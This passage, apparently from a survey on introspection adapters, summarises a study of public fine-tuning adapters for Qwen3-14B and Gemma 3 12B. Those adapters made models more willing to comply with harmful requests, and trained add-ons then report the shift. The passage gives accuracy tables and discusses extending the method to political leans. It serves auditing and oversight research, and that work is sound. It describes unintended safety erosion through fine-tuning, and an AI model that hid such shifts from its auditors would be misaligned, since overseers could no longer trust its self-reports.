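For the adapters described so far, researchers usually chose a behaviour or topic, trained it into a model, and then trained the adapter to name it. An acquired lean isn't chosen in advance, because the people who fine-tune the model don't intend it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) come closest to this situation in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 adapters that other people had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, including 121 for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma 3 12B. Judging by the adapters' names, their purposes range from answering medical questions and translating to talking like a pirate.

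The researchers gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as weapons, fraud and malware. A judge scored every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The side effect in a category is the fine-tuned model's mean score minus the original model's, as in Graham and colleagues' measure of political stance. The researchers labelled a change smaller than 0.08 "largely unchanged", an increase of at least 0.08 but less than 0.60 "slightly riskier", and an increase of 0.60 or more "substantially riskier". Decreases got matching "safer" labels. On average, the models became riskier in many categories but safer on copyright.

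Yoshida and colleagues also redesigned the adapter. At each layer, an ordinary introspection adapter computes its correction from the layer's input, without using what the fine-tuning adds at that layer. Their version reads the original output and the addition separately:

h = h₀ + B[A₀N(h₀) ; A₁N(Δh)]

Here h₀ is the original layer's output and Δh is what fine-tuning adds to it. N rescales each of them, A₀ and A₁ compress them to short lists of numbers, the semicolon joins the two lists, and B expands the result to full size. Keeping h₀ and Δh separate seems to matter, since performance on new models and new categories dropped sharply when the researchers fed the sum of the two into both branches instead.

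They trained the adapters on nine categories and tested them on unseen models, on the four remaining categories, and on both together. The table shows how often each method correctly identified whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. The "probe" is a classifier that reads the fine-tuned model's internal activations while the model processes the question.

| Test | Always the commonest label | No adapter | Ordinary adapter | Redesigned adapter | Probe |
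|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, Qwen | 64.6% | 12.9% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 66.4% |
| New models, Gemma | 53.7% | 29.4% | 52.7% | 60.6% | 50.9% |
| New categories, Qwen | 43.7% | 26.7% | 62.1% | 66.9% | 64.8% |
| New categories, Gemma | 45.0% | 23.2% | 60.9% | 61.2% | 64.7% |
| Both new, Qwen | 48.4% | 22.3% | 47.0% | 56.3% | 45.0% |
| Both new, Gemma | 51.0% | 31.8% | 43.6% | 51.9% | 47.1% |

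The figures without an adapter look worse than they should because any answer that didn't contain exactly one of the five set labels counted as wrong. The first column is a better baseline, and compared with it, both adapters did well on new categories for models included in their training. When both the categories and the models were new, the redesigned adapter's advantage shrank to 8 points for Qwen and 1 point for Gemma. On a measure that weights all three labels equally, the redesigned adapter for Gemma did worse than random guessing (26.3 against 31.3), which suggests that it mostly repeated common answers.

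The probe was often about as accurate as the adapters, and Yoshida and colleagues concede that these results alone don't establish a practical advantage for training models to report. But an adapter can also write an account of what changed. On reports of 200 to 300 words, both kinds of adapter did much better than the fine-tuned models without an adapter. The redesigned adapter had the best combined score for coverage and precision in all six comparisons, though the ordinary one had slightly higher coverage in one of them.

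One of the 13 categories, "Political persuasion and elections", measures compliance with harmful requests rather than political stance. A model that became equally willing to write propaganda for either side would therefore count as riskier, while one that moved far to the right but still refused such requests would count as unchanged. The category has only 20 requests, so two replies that each score one point higher are enough to change the result from "largely unchanged" to "slightly riskier". It was one of four categories held back from training, and the published accuracy combines all four.

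### What a political version would need

Of the changes tested so far, these side effects are most like an acquired lean, because they emerged from data collected for other purposes and vary in size. Adapting the method to politics would mean replacing the harm scores with stance scores. The adapter would learn to output, for example, "I moved right on criminal justice" when Δ for that topic was clearly negative. Yoshida and colleagues' collection might be a good place to start. Several of its Gemma adapters have "reagan" in their names but so far have only safety scores.

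Training an adapter to report these changes would first require measuring the stance of hundreds of fine-tuned models, and any errors in those measurements would carry over into the reports. In Kamal and colleagues' experiments, Political Compass scores moved even after training on mathematics. An adapter trained on labels from that test would learn to report political shifts that hadn't happened. Labels would be more reliable if they required agreement between a model's free answers and its forced choices.

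The threshold for "unchanged" would also have to be wider. A change of 0.08 is only 2% of the 1-to-5 scale, and repeated measurements of the same political shift in GPT-4.1 differed by a few percent of the whole scale. The threshold for a substantial change, 15% of the scale, is more sensible. GPT-4.1's average shift after economics training would exceed it, while Gemma's shift of 0.04 by the judge's scores would be hard to distinguish from noise.

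Averaging weights might reduce the work of producing training models. If mixing a left-trained and a right-trained model gives a stance between the two, as Boëlle and colleagues' method assumes for other behaviours, researchers could make many moderately leaning models from a few strongly leaning ones. They would still have to check the stance of at least some mixtures.

An adapter works only with versions of the model it was trained on, and training it requires access to the weights. A company that hosts thousands of fine-tuned versions of its own model could therefore use one much more easily than an outside auditor. Like an untrained self-label, an adapter would be most useful for topics that no existing test covers, so it should be evaluated on shifts that involve topics and kinds of training data left out of its own training. For example, economics data would make a good final test for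 an adapter trained on leans that came from data about music, sport and workplace advice.

The adapter's error rates would then determine how to use it. In the earlier invented example, where 20% of models had a lean, a report raised the probability of a lean to 60% and silence lowered it to 16%. Suppose an adapter doubles the reporting rate from 30% to 60% but also raises the false-report rate from 5% to 16%. The chance of a lean would then be only 48% after a report and 11% after silence. Silence would be more reassuring, but a company that acted on every report would be wrong about half the time.
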